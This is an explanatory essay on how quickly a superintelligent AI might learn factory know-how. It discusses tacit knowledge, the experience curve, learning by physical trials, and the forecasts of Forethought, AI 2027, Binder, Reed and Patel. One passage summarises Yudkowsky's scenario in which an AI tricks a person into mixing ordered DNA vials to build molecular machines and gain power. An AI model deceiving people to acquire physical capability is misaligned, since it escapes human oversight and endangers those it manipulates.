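# How fast superintelligent AI could learn on the job in physical industry, and what sets the pace

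## What the question asks and how learning speed can be measured

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, and researchers who forecast its economic effects give estimates ranging from weeks to decades for how soon it could run factories, build machines and develop new technology. Much of the disagreement concerns know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work. People gain most of it on the job, by doing a task in its real setting and observing the results. A system that thinks far faster than any engineer may still have to wait for an oven to heat or a test part to fail, and it is unclear how much of industrial learning is thinking and how much is waiting. All the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from factories managed by humans and from much weaker AI systems.

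### What a newcomer to a motor plant would lack

Suppose a superintelligent system takes over a plant that makes electric motors. The plant stamps thin steel sheets and stacks them into a core, winds copper wire through the slots, soaks the windings in resin, cures the resin in an oven, fits a rotor and tests the finished motor. On its first morning, the system can read everything people have written down, including drawings, material specifications, machine manuals, maintenance logs, years of test records and the published literature on electromagnetism and metal forming. It could use these to calculate the torque of a motor that nobody has built, and it might well find mistakes in the drawings.

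The system could not read that one winding machine pulls the wire too tight on humid days if nobody ever recorded it. An operator may know this, or may ease the tension on such days without having noticed the pattern. The system can learn from the operator by watching and asking. But there are other things nobody in the building knows, such as how resin from a new supplier will flow into these particular slots, and somebody has to pour some of the resin to find out.

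Economists and philosophers call the unwritten part of know-how tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but learn to recognise it only at the bedside. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958) in which Polanyi extends the point to industry. He found that even in cloth and steel making, both highly developed technologies, efficiency and quality depend on an "unspecifiable know-how".

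An AI may still be able to acquire tacit knowledge. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that someone may find out how cyclists balance. But he held that a learner who has all the parts of a skill must still discover how to coordinate them, and that a teacher's instructions work only if the pupil makes the effort to fill in what they leave out. In the motor plant, cameras and force sensors might record much that the operator cannot put into words, but a robot arm using that recording would probably still need some attempts before it wound good coils.

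### Three tasks that may take different lengths of time

People already run the winding machine, so the system can study competent work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. The essay includes the operation of factory machines as an example of knowledge that training data may lack. Forethought acknowledges that skills peculiar to one role would take longer to learn, because the system would have to shadow the one person who has them.

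Bringing a new production process to good yield is a different matter. Yield is the share of units that come out usable. If the plant replaces round wire with thick copper bars that machines bend and weld, no operator in the building will have run that line, and the early motors will come out slowly and with many defects. Manufacturers use the term "ramp-up" for the period between a plant's first output and its planned volume and quality. It can be long even for capable people under pressure. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that direct labour per airframe at Boeing's wartime bomber plant took almost three years to fall to about a tenth of its starting level. The system can learn from similar lines elsewhere, but some of the information it needs will emerge only as the new line runs.

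Finally, suppose the owners want a motor with a magnet material that nobody has made yet. There is no skilled worker to copy and no production line to adjust, and the material may be impossible or too expensive. In a lecture that Beira reproduces, Polanyi held that trying out a machine tests whether it is practical, not whether a law of nature is true. Someone who claims an invention is claiming that all the difficulties of developing it, including commercial ones, will be overcome, and Polanyi thought only practice could test that claim.

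Jovanovic (1995) draws a similar line in economics between invention, which comes from research and development, and improvement, which comes from experience. Improvement can reach several hundred per cent in some activities, but it probably has a ceiling on any single process, so long-run growth depends on invention. A short learning time for existing jobs therefore does not imply a short one for new technology. An AI system that learned every job in the motor plant within a month would have caught up with present practice, but its speed would be weak evidence about how long the new magnet would take.

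### Learning time and building time

Many of the published numbers on this subject are doubling times, meaning the time a quantity such as the stock of robots or total output takes to double. Most of them measure something other than learning. Doubling times matter to forecasts of an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories and physical production grows rapidly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, tentatively puts the first doublings of the robot stock at about a year each, though one line of its appendix gives "a few years". It suggests that later technology might reach a limit of days or weeks per doubling, by analogy with fruit flies and other fast-breeding animals.

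The note arrives at one year in two ways. The first starts from the physical capital of American manufacturing, which is worth about twice the value the sector adds each year. This suggests a doubling in two years, which the note shortens by assuming that superhuman management would raise productivity two- to fourfold. The second estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would recover its cost in five months. Having to build new factories, and to build them quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years, and saving on human planners and engineers lowers it to a year or less.

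In the second calculation the robots can perform every physical task as well as a person from the day they appear, and both assume AI systems that already control machines competently, so the learning is finished before either calculation begins. The same holds for several other estimates. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks, the time it takes to work 1,000 hours without a break. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate a doubling roughly every year, assuming that labour is free. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) assumes that robots can already do most manual work, then estimates how many industry could produce from the record of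 comparable products, factory construction times and the supply of components. Slow estimates can have the same starting point. In Asterisk's published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working humanoid prototype and a stock of 100 million or a billion robots. That estimate includes some learning, since the robots must also become cheap and easy to repair, but it counts only the time after the prototype works.

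Learning and building affect each other. Some experiments need equipment that has to be built first, so Forethought expects certain technologies to be developed only once the industrial explosion is under way. Each new factory also supplies experience. Forethought allows for this when it estimates that the robot stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. That estimate is based on the experience curve, the most common measure of industrial learning.

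### The experience curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of airplanes against their number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the graphs were close to straight lines. A straight line of this kind corresponds to the formula

C = C0 × N^(−α)

where N is cumulative production, C is the cost of the Nth unit, C0 is the cost of the first and α is the learning exponent. This is the experience curve, also called Wright's law. Each time N doubles, cost falls to 2^(−α) of its previous value, no matter how large N already was. After k doublings it has fallen to 2^(−αk). Setting that equal to one half gives k = 1/α, so the reciprocal of the learning exponent is the number of production doublings that halves the cost.

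Wright's airframes are the standard example. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, gives the labour for the Nth airframe as proportional to N^(−1/3). With α = 1/3, each doubling multiplies the labour by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, a fall of about 21%, and three doublings halve it. At this rate, if the first motor of a new type took eight hours of labour, the eighth would take four hours, the 64th two and the 512th one. Aircraft planners rounded the 79% to 80%, and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* discusses the curve's nicknames, the "Minus One-third Curve or the Eighty Per Cent Curve".

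| Learning exponent α | Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings that halve the cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 13% | 5 | 32 times |
| 1/3 | 21% | 3 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2 | 4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 times |

Industries differ about as much as the rows of this table. Ahern and Ritschel (2025), who write about defence budgets, describe Wright's constant percentage as a fall in the cumulative average cost (the average over all units so far), not in the cost of the latest unit. Over long runs the slope is nearly the same for both measures. With α = 1/3, the average settles at about one and a half times the latest unit's cost, and both drop by about 21% per doubling.

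The formula doesn't include time, so a steep experience curve can go with slow progress per year, and a shallow one with fast progress. If a plant makes 1,000 motors a day from the start, its cumulative production reaches 2,000 on the second day and 4,000 on the fourth, but the tenth doubling takes 512 days. If annual output doubled every year, cumulative production would eventually double every year too, and with α = 1/3 cost would halve every three years.

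The formula also does not identify a cause. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Mishina quotes Wright's own explanations, which included workers becoming more proficient, machine set-up time being spread over more units, and the use of less skilled labour as tooling improved. Spreading set-up time is an economy of scale and requires no learning. Mishina adds that in most data the rate of output and cumulative output rise together, so statistics alone can seldom separate scale from learning. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that policymakers have nonetheless often read the relationship as causal, and have supported young industries so that greater cumulative output would lower their costs.

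For superintelligence, the most important of these ambiguities is what cumulative output stands for. It may represent practice by the workers or feedback from the shop floor to the engineers. Mishina also mentions models that replace cumulative output with elapsed time, which he calls learning by thinking. If costs at the motor plant fell because engineers had months to reflect, a much faster thinker could shorten that time, but it would still need the batches if costs fell because each one revealed a new fault. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* raised a related doubt on the online forum LessWrong, suggesting that Wright's law ought to differ between levels of intelligence.

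The economist Kenneth Arrow, who brought Wright's finding into economic growth theory in 1962, had already qualified the idea that production alone leads to learning. Geanakoplos recounts that Arrow surveyed theories of learning and concluded that learning comes from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones. On that view, making the ten-thousandth motor on an unchanged line adds very little learning, so the number of motors made is a poor measure of opportunities to learn.

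### Counting trials instead of units

A better unit for this purpose is the physical trial, one attempt in the real world with an observable result, such as a production run, a test part or a prototype. Trials belong to learning cycles. In each cycle somebody chooses a change, tries it, measures the result and decides what to try next. As a first approximation,

learning time ≈ number of trials that must follow one another × duration of each trial

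with the choosing, measuring and deciding counted in the duration. The words "must follow one another" carry much of the weight. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay that doubts whether AI systems could become generally superintelligent inside a data centre at all, rests its case on the claim that skill at solving problems requires "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". Anyone who expects fast learning has to explain why the series would be short or its steps quick.

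Suppose the motor plant has air bubbles in its cured resin. Each cycle of choosing an oven temperature, curing a batch, cutting a few motors open and deciding on the next temperature takes two days. If the plant needs 50 cycles in a row, the fix takes 100 days. A good simulation of resin flow could rule out most temperatures in advance. This is learning before doing, which means solving problems by theory, simulation or laboratory work before production starts. Sensors inside the motor could show where and when the bubbles form, so that the plant learns as much from one batch as it otherwise would from several. That would raise sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves for a given amount of real-world data or number of trials. Ten ovens could run ten temperatures at once, but they would probably not reduce 50 rounds to five, because the best temperatures for a later round depend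 on the results of earlier ones, and the plant may learn more from one well-chosen batch than from several chosen blindly.

Faster thinking also shortens the cycle itself, up to a point. If a human team spends twelve days on analysis and debate for every two days of curing and cutting, a system that thought instantly would be seven times faster. Any further gain would require a quicker way to cure and inspect. In other cases, thinking takes up hardly any of the time. A full test of whether the resin survives 5,000 hours of heat takes about seven months, and three tests in a row take more than a year and a half, even if the system interprets the results instantly. A test at a higher temperature might give an answer in weeks if the resin ages the same way when hotter, but the plant may need at least one slow test to confirm that it does.

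## The case that learning would take weeks to about a year

Forecasters who expect fast learning generally accept that some tests, such as ageing a resin for seven months, cannot be sped up. But they think that a superintelligence would need few such tests to learn most of the work people now do, or that it could learn while the factories are being built. Their shortest estimates, of days or weeks, are for single inventions or for the growth of an economy that robots already run. They expect learning the jobs people already do to take months to about a year.

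### Learning from very few observations

The boldest claims about learning from little evidence come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In his essay *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagined a perfect reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple. He thought that by the third frame it would be seriously considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's mechanics. He added a parable in which a very clever human race receives short coded pictures from another universe and, after long thought, works out a great deal about that universe.

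The argument depends on how much information each observation can provide. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of equally likely explanations, so ten perfectly chosen observations can single out one explanation from 1,024, and twenty can do so from about a million. A camera frame contains millions of bits, and Yudkowsky argued that people extract only a tiny part of what such data could tell them. If the motor plant had a thousand possible causes for the air bubbles in its resin, ten very well-chosen observations might be enough to identify the right one, where a human team needed 50 batches.

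But the observations have to bear on the question. No reasoner could work out from a film of a falling apple how a new supplier's resin will flow around copper wire, because the film contains almost no information about that. The apple example also concerns basic physical laws, which are few and hold everywhere, whereas much of the know-how in a plant is specific to that plant, such as which winding machine pulls too tight on humid days.

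Yudkowsky did once estimate how long a physical technology would take, in a book chapter of the same year, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his scenario, an AI that had worked out how proteins fold would email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, some of which advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. It would pay somebody to mix the vials that arrived, or trick them into doing it. The resulting proteins would form a primitive molecular machine that could take instructions and build better machines. He guessed that this might take about a week. He described much the same route in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue more broadly that a superintelligence would gain power in ways people cannot foresee. That argument does not depend on a timetable for factories.

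The one-week estimate is for a single invention, with no existing plant or skilled worker to learn from. It leaves little room for failure, since three rounds of orders at 72 hours each would take nine days. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most catalogued proteins, but nobody has built such a molecular machine, so predicting how proteins fold was evidently not the only obstacle. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably also be far better than people at designing the machine.

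The other short figures are growth rates. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week. They describe three phases of industrial growth, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then run factories that replicate themselves, and finally build things atom by atom. The economy could double weekly only if a great deal of learning had already happened. None of these writers claims that a superintelligence would master industry as a whole in days or weeks.

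In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the title as a dismissive name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argued that an AI, however clever, could not find out how human cells age or produce a working fusion reactor just by thinking about past experiments. Somebody has to build the instruments, run new experiments and wait for the results, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism.

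Hardly anyone expects know-how to come from thought alone, though this is a good objection to those who do. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, and in Yudkowsky's story somebody still has to mix the vials. They differ over how many experiments a superintelligence would need, and a general argument can't settle that, because the number depends on the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have considered at length how good AI systems might become but have hardly considered how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes starting from one precisely defined technology, such as a probe that copies itself at another star, and then specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they can use. Until somebody does this for a new magnet material, there is little to support a forecast that developing it would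 take one week or ten years.

### Learning existing jobs from recorded work

Most arguments for fast learning concern work that people can already do. In his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson considers what would follow a software intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI software without more chips. The resulting systems would be superb at AI research, because their makers would have trained them for it, but would lack data on most other jobs. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries they would learn to automate most of the work within a year after the explosion.

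Davidson argues that a learning method developed inside a data centre could work in a factory, because a learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when a network it trained does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm DeepMind used for chess, also mastered Go. Engineers designed the transformer, a type of network, to process text, and then found that it also handled images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory. Davidson thinks an AI company would have an easier task than evolution, since it could look for algorithms that transfer. It could develop one on coding and mathematics, test it on accounting software, a government's complicated IT systems and a few physical tasks, and revise it until it did well on all of them.

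His examples show that one algorithm can serve in many fields, but some of them show little about how much data it needs in each. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, in a simulation where the rules were exact and losing did no damage. A motor plant cannot wind tens of millions of trial coils. Humans are better evidence, because they learn new trades from limited practice and so prove that such efficiency is possible. Davidson sees several ways for AI to reach it. Training methods could improve, though he is unsure they would improve enough. Systems could get better at learning a job within their working memory, without retraining. They could also generate practice data from a few real examples, or companies could search many new approaches at once. He expects some combination of these to make AI at least as sample-efficient as people.

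Davidson's 300 years of experience per occupation would come from a thousand people who record their screens and wear head cameras. If a winding machine jams in a particular way once in 50 years of work, the recordings would contain about six such jams, more than most operators see in a career. But no single recording would run longer than four months. If a worn wire guide scratched the insulation and the motor failed three years later, no recording would show both events. Filming from January to April would also miss the humid days of August.

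Combining the records could close some of this gap. Some of the thousand operators would be using new machines and others ten-year-old ones, so the AI could estimate how a typical machine wears over time, much as demographers estimate life expectancy from one year's deaths at every age. Warranty claims and maintenance logs could connect some old decisions to later failures. This works where the machines are alike and someone has recorded their ages, but it works badly for a process that is only a year old.

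Recordings have other limits too. A head camera does not measure how hard a hand is pulling. It also records people doing their normal work, so if no operator has ever wound a coil at half the usual tension, 300 years of film won't show what happens, and the plant has to run that trial itself.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* objects that better sample efficiency cannot replace data that doesn't yet exist, either because the knowledge is in people's heads or because nobody has run the studies. The article is mainly about the skills of AI research, and it predicts that even the most ambitious plans for producing the missing data would take months or years. Davidson's plan deals fairly well with knowledge in people's heads, because those people can wear cameras, but less well with missing studies. The new line of bent copper bars would depend on many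 trials that nobody has run yet.

The one-year guess is therefore best read as an estimate for existing jobs. After four months of recording, it leaves eight months to reach agreements with companies, train the systems and put them to work. Manual jobs would also require robots or other machines that the systems can control.

### Companies that keep their data to themselves

Davidson is more confident that an AI could learn from the recordings than that companies would hand them over. Private data protects many companies from their rivals. If the motor maker gave an AI company its winding data, the AI company could sell the resulting skill to every other motor maker. Davidson notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

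The AI company could respond by offering the motor maker more than its expected future profits, perhaps paid in the AI company's own shares. It could afford this because data from many firms, combined with AI labour, could be worth far more across the economy than any one firm could earn from its own portion. The owner might still refuse because she likes running her business, or might hold out for more of the gains.

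Davidson finds another arrangement more convincing, in which the AI company trains a system on the motor maker's data and lets only the motor maker use it. The motor maker would keep its advantage over rivals, but its know-how would be in an AI system instead of in its employees. He admits that learning would be slower than with pooled data and that the arrangement might still fail. The owner may not trust the AI company to keep its promise, employees may resist being replaced, and some firms are slow to adopt anything new. Legal barriers might also cause delay, though he doubts they would matter much. In the end he relies on competition, because he thinks that once one company in an industry has adopted AI, its rivals will find it very hard not to do the same.

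Learning could take much longer if plants don't pool their recordings. A plant with 20 winding operators would produce less than seven years of experience in four months, and would need 15 years to collect 300 years of it. The AI may need far less than 300, since a person learns to wind coils in much less than seven years. A sample-efficient system could probably learn the everyday work from one plant's recordings, but it would lack experience of the rare jams and faults. Some companies also face less competitive pressure to pool. A local monopoly or a supplier of secret military equipment could refuse for much longer than a maker of fan motors, and Davidson's guess of one year doesn't cover industries without competition.

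### Designing robots while factories are being built

A system that understands a job perfectly still needs a body or a machine to do it. Damon Binder's estimate that output could double every year assumed free labour. He has separately examined which machines would have to supply that labour and whether anyone would know how to build them. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do essentially all the work people do remotely. He treats this as a much lower standard than superintelligence.

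Binder began with an economy that exists only to build more of itself. He took American data on what each industry buys from the others and replaced human labour with robots and computer chips. Consumer goods and most services, including the work of waiters, teachers and lawyers, almost disappeared, which left most jobs in construction, machinery and other heavy industry. He then split those jobs into tasks using O*NET, an American database of occupations, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

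| Kind of task | Share of labour | What could replace the worker, according to Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is no longer needed or that can be done remotely | More than half | AI software |
| Operating vehicles and machines such as cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones and small robots that carry them |
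| Moving things and working by hand | 33% | Industrial arms and several kinds of robot |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can remove sources of variation. Another 32% is outdoors, and the remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially difficult because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

Binder expects an AI to learn to control these machines quickly. A person can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within a few hours and proficiently within months, and even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. An AI practicing day and night on one machine would accumulate 3,000 hours in about four months. Binder argues that an AI that can do all remote work would already have to be good at spatial reasoning, continual learning and tacit knowledge, and that whatever one copy learned, the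 others could receive.

His evidence about robot bodies comes largely from robots that people control remotely. If an operator wearing a headset can get a robot to load a dishwasher, the body can do the task and only the control is missing. AI Frontiers adds that amputees weld and farm with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that production demands so much dexterity today because people designed it for workers with hands. A new motor plant could use parts that slide into place along guides. Binder thinks that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few per cent of tasks, especially routing floppy cables and working by touch in places nobody can see. Motor plants have some of this work, because somebody has to route the loose ends of the windings to their terminals.

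The argument is weaker for the robots than for the controls. Binder says he has not graded every construction task by difficulty, as a rigorous answer would require. He also grants that choreographed videos make reliability hard to judge, since a robot that can load a dishwasher once might break down within a week.

Binder's argument does not depend on the first robots being good, because he expects that making enough of them would take several years anyway. Manufacturers could build robots with plausible strength and dexterity, put them to work and see where they fail. The AI systems operating the robots could then explain what went wrong and design better ones. He thinks this would take a lot of engineering but no new science. If production took four years and learning took two, doing both at once might take about four years instead of six.

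The saving would be smaller if early mistakes were hard to undo. A technician can replace a poor gripper in an afternoon, but a factory laid out for the wrong robot may need rebuilding. Binder also gives no separate figure for learning. Learning could take two months or three years and still fit inside a four-year buildout, so it could be slow even if he is right that it would add little delay.

### The AI Futures Project's scenarios

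*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describes a much faster buildout. By mid-2028, a fictional AI system called Agent-5 is far ahead of the best humans in every field. The United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they were self-sufficient, and trade with the human economy shortens the actual doubling time.

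In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, come close to stating a learning time. Agent-5 has only "a few months of real-world experience in most professions", but it makes up for this by having read every book on every subject, reasoning about each decision at the level of a genius and learning faster than any person. Some people therefore remain better than Agent-5 at niche skills, but only for a short period. In the story, then, a few months is enough for nearly all existing jobs, though the note gives no calculation to support this.

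Another note puts Agent-5's thinking speed at about 200 times that of a person, so its copies experience a century of thinking in six months. In the motor plant, Agent-5 could do the equivalent of 400 days of human thinking in the two days needed to cure a batch and cut it open, so it could plan the next batch with extraordinary care. But it could still run only about 90 such batches one after another in six months, and a system that thought 2,000 times as fast as a person could not run any more.

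Daniel Kokotajlo, the Project's founder, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he expects superintelligences to learn to operate robots "incredibly fast", because by definition they would need no more data than people do. He thinks producing enough robots would be the greater bottleneck. But needing no more data than a person doesn't determine how long that data takes to collect. People need years to become good toolmakers. An AI that was only as sample-efficient as people would need as many hours of practice, and could finish sooner only by dividing the practice among many robots or by replacing some of it with reading and simulation. Kokotajlo does, however, expect superintelligences to be more sample-efficient than humans.

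*AI 2027* bases the speed of its factory conversion on wartime examples. Kokotajlo points to American car factories that switched to making aircraft during the Second World War, when output grew by orders of magnitude, and to Ukraine's more recent expansion of drone production. He and his colleagues guessed that superintelligent management could make such a conversion about five times faster. They reasoned that the best industrial managers seem much better than other good ones, which suggests that humans are not close to any limit. Kokotajlo argues that if Elon Musk can build up production twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. His estimate includes political and regulatory delays, which he says are why the conversion takes a whole year in the scenario.

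He acknowledges that there are no real data on this. Differences between managers may also reflect money, authority or appetite for risk, and they cannot show how far away the limit is. A fivefold speed-up would cut the learning time at Boeing's wartime bomber plant from almost three years to about seven months, but only if at least four-fifths of that time was spent on things that better management could eliminate.

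The one-year doubling time is based on a separate comparison in Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, between the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory and the weight of the vehicles it makes. The factory makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and probably weighs well under a million tons. If it could make more factories at that rate, it would reproduce its own weight within eight months. However, a ton of cars is probably easier to make than a ton of machine tools, and the people running the Shanghai factory already know how to make its product.

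The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A footnote to the scenario, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or doubling every 16 months. These growth rates cannot be used to estimate how fast a superintelligence would learn on the job, because governments in the scenario restrict both AI progress and robot production, and superintelligence arrives only at the end of the period.

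### Human workers under AI direction

Before there are enough robots, a superintelligence could learn through people. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers move to the economic zones for high pay, and Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to talk them through every detail of building a factory. Kokotajlo imagines hiring people who know nothing about construction and having a superintelligence watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. Forethought treats this as the first stage of its industrial explosion and argues that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Binder relies on workers guided by AI to fill gaps in automation. He calculates that if machines cut the labour needed for construction to a tenth, the existing workforce could build ten times as much.

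These claims are about output, but the same arrangement would also produce experience. Suppose the system asks an operator at the motor plant to lower the winding tension slightly, then looks at the coil through her phone. She might never have tried this small physical trial on her own, so it can supply what recordings of normal work leave out. A hundred thousand directed workers would provide more than 8,000 years of such experience in a month. They could start before anyone had built a suitable robot, and no robot yet matches their hands and sense of touch.

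They would still work at human speed, and someone has to pay for the spoiled coils. They could also mislead the system. A skilled operator told to lower the tension may also shift her grip to keep the wire straight, without noticing. The system would see a good coil on camera and could conclude that the lower tension was enough. A robot that later uses the same setting with a rigid grip may then produce loose coils. Gloves with force sensors might reveal the missing movement. An unskilled worker without this habit would fail, which would make the gap in the instructions obvious.

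## The case that learning would take many years

People who expect slow learning mostly accept that AI systems may soon become very good at programming and AI research. They doubt that this would make the systems good at running factories, because the experience needed for that work does not exist in a form that anyone could study inside a data centre. Transformer reports that they expect the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, or perhaps 20 or longer, while their opponents expect them to take months. Few give a figure specifically for factories. Some of their arguments are about learning itself, and others are about whether companies and governments would let an AI system try things at all.

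### Practice that a data centre cannot provide

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest version of the argument about missing experience in *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026). He argues that AI systems improving themselves in isolation would only appear to approach superintelligence. He expects them to get better and better at tests without getting much better at the work the tests stand for. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

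Reed starts from the claim that skill comes from practice. AI systems have outscored law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to work as lawyers, and he takes this unevenness as a sign that they become good at whatever they get to practise. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. Reed reports that at Mechanize, a company that builds such practice tasks, one engineer spends about a week on each task to fix a single observed failure.

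Reed then claims that AI companies lack the material for practising most jobs. Programmers publish their actual code, so a model that predicts code well is already doing part of the job. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice, and he compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The manual for a winding machine, for example, explains how to set the tension but doesn't record anyone setting it, watching the wire and correcting a mistake.

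Reed argues that better sample efficiency would not help where there is no data to learn from. He does not think simulation can supply that data either, because a system cannot judge its success at a task it does not yet understand. Automatic grading is unreliable even in programming. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. He adds, more speculatively, that customers' preferences do not exist as data until people reveal them by buying things, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He concludes that the missing data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves.

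Most people who expect fast learning could accept that skill needs practice. AI companies lack the data today, but Davidson's plan to film workers would change that. The conclusion that learning would take many years therefore depends on the claims that sample efficiency and simulation cannot replace the missing experience. Both are plausible for a system that never leaves the data centre, but they imply much less about a system connected to a factory. Once the motor plant has cured one batch of the new resin, the system has some data, and its sample efficiency may determine whether the plant needs ten more batches or ten thousand. Reed himself doubts, in a footnote, that an AI could design a better drone without advice from someone at the front or the chance to see its first prototypes crash. A good workshop might provide both within weeks.

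His doubt about judging success is also less serious for factories than for some of his own examples, such as whether an AI could tell from a test that its successor had become better at winning the presidency. Once a motor is built, engineers can measure on a test bench whether it delivers its rated torque, and they can saw it open to look for bubbles in the resin. Other industrial outcomes are harder to judge, including whether the motor will last 15 years and whether customers will pay extra for a quieter one.

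Reed anticipates the objection that an isolated system could develop an excellent general learning method and then apply it in a factory. Evolution tested learning methods on a varied set of real problems, and he asks how the system could tell which of two methods was better without doing the same. Davidson would test them on a few physical tasks, but nobody knows whether a few would be enough. A method could do well at folding laundry, where a mistake is visible at once, and fail at curing resin, where the result isn't known for two days.

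Reed credits another point to Herbie Bradley, who makes a similar case on social media. The tasks that need doing may change as AI takes over some of them, so recordings of today's work would go out of date. If an AI wound coils three times as fast as the operators had, the resin oven might become the main source of defects, and no earlier recording would show how to run it at that pace.

The essay gives no number of years, but Reed offered Transformer a rough estimate based on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated the work and answered an AI's questions, he suspects that AI developers would need months of recordings before they could begin training. The first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen AI's takeoff by several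 years. This estimate is a judgement that partly reflects today's training methods. Transformer adds that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for those methods.

If Reed is right, no system could become a superintelligence until it had worked in much of the economy. Superintelligence would arrive later than the fast forecasts assume, but it would already have a good deal of industrial experience.

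### Learning that waits for deployment and then spreads

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, thinks the main obstacle is that current models cannot learn as they work. His essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) calls the lack of this ability, which researchers call continual learning, a huge bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers train a language model on all its data before they release it, and to update it they have to retrain it on the old and new material together.

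At present, users can do little more than give a model written instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He thinks nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became. In the essay, published on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person does. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AI companies to release a first version of this ability within a year, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

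Patel argues that the gap is large by comparing how much data people and models use. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens, or pieces of words, by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as she has, even if her 16 years of physical experience count as training data.

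He argues that building larger models would not close the gap. In the standard formula for a language model's error, one term shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the data grows. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the first term, so it would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. This is a good reason to think that a superintelligence would have to learn differently from today's language models, but it does not show that a better method would take long to find.

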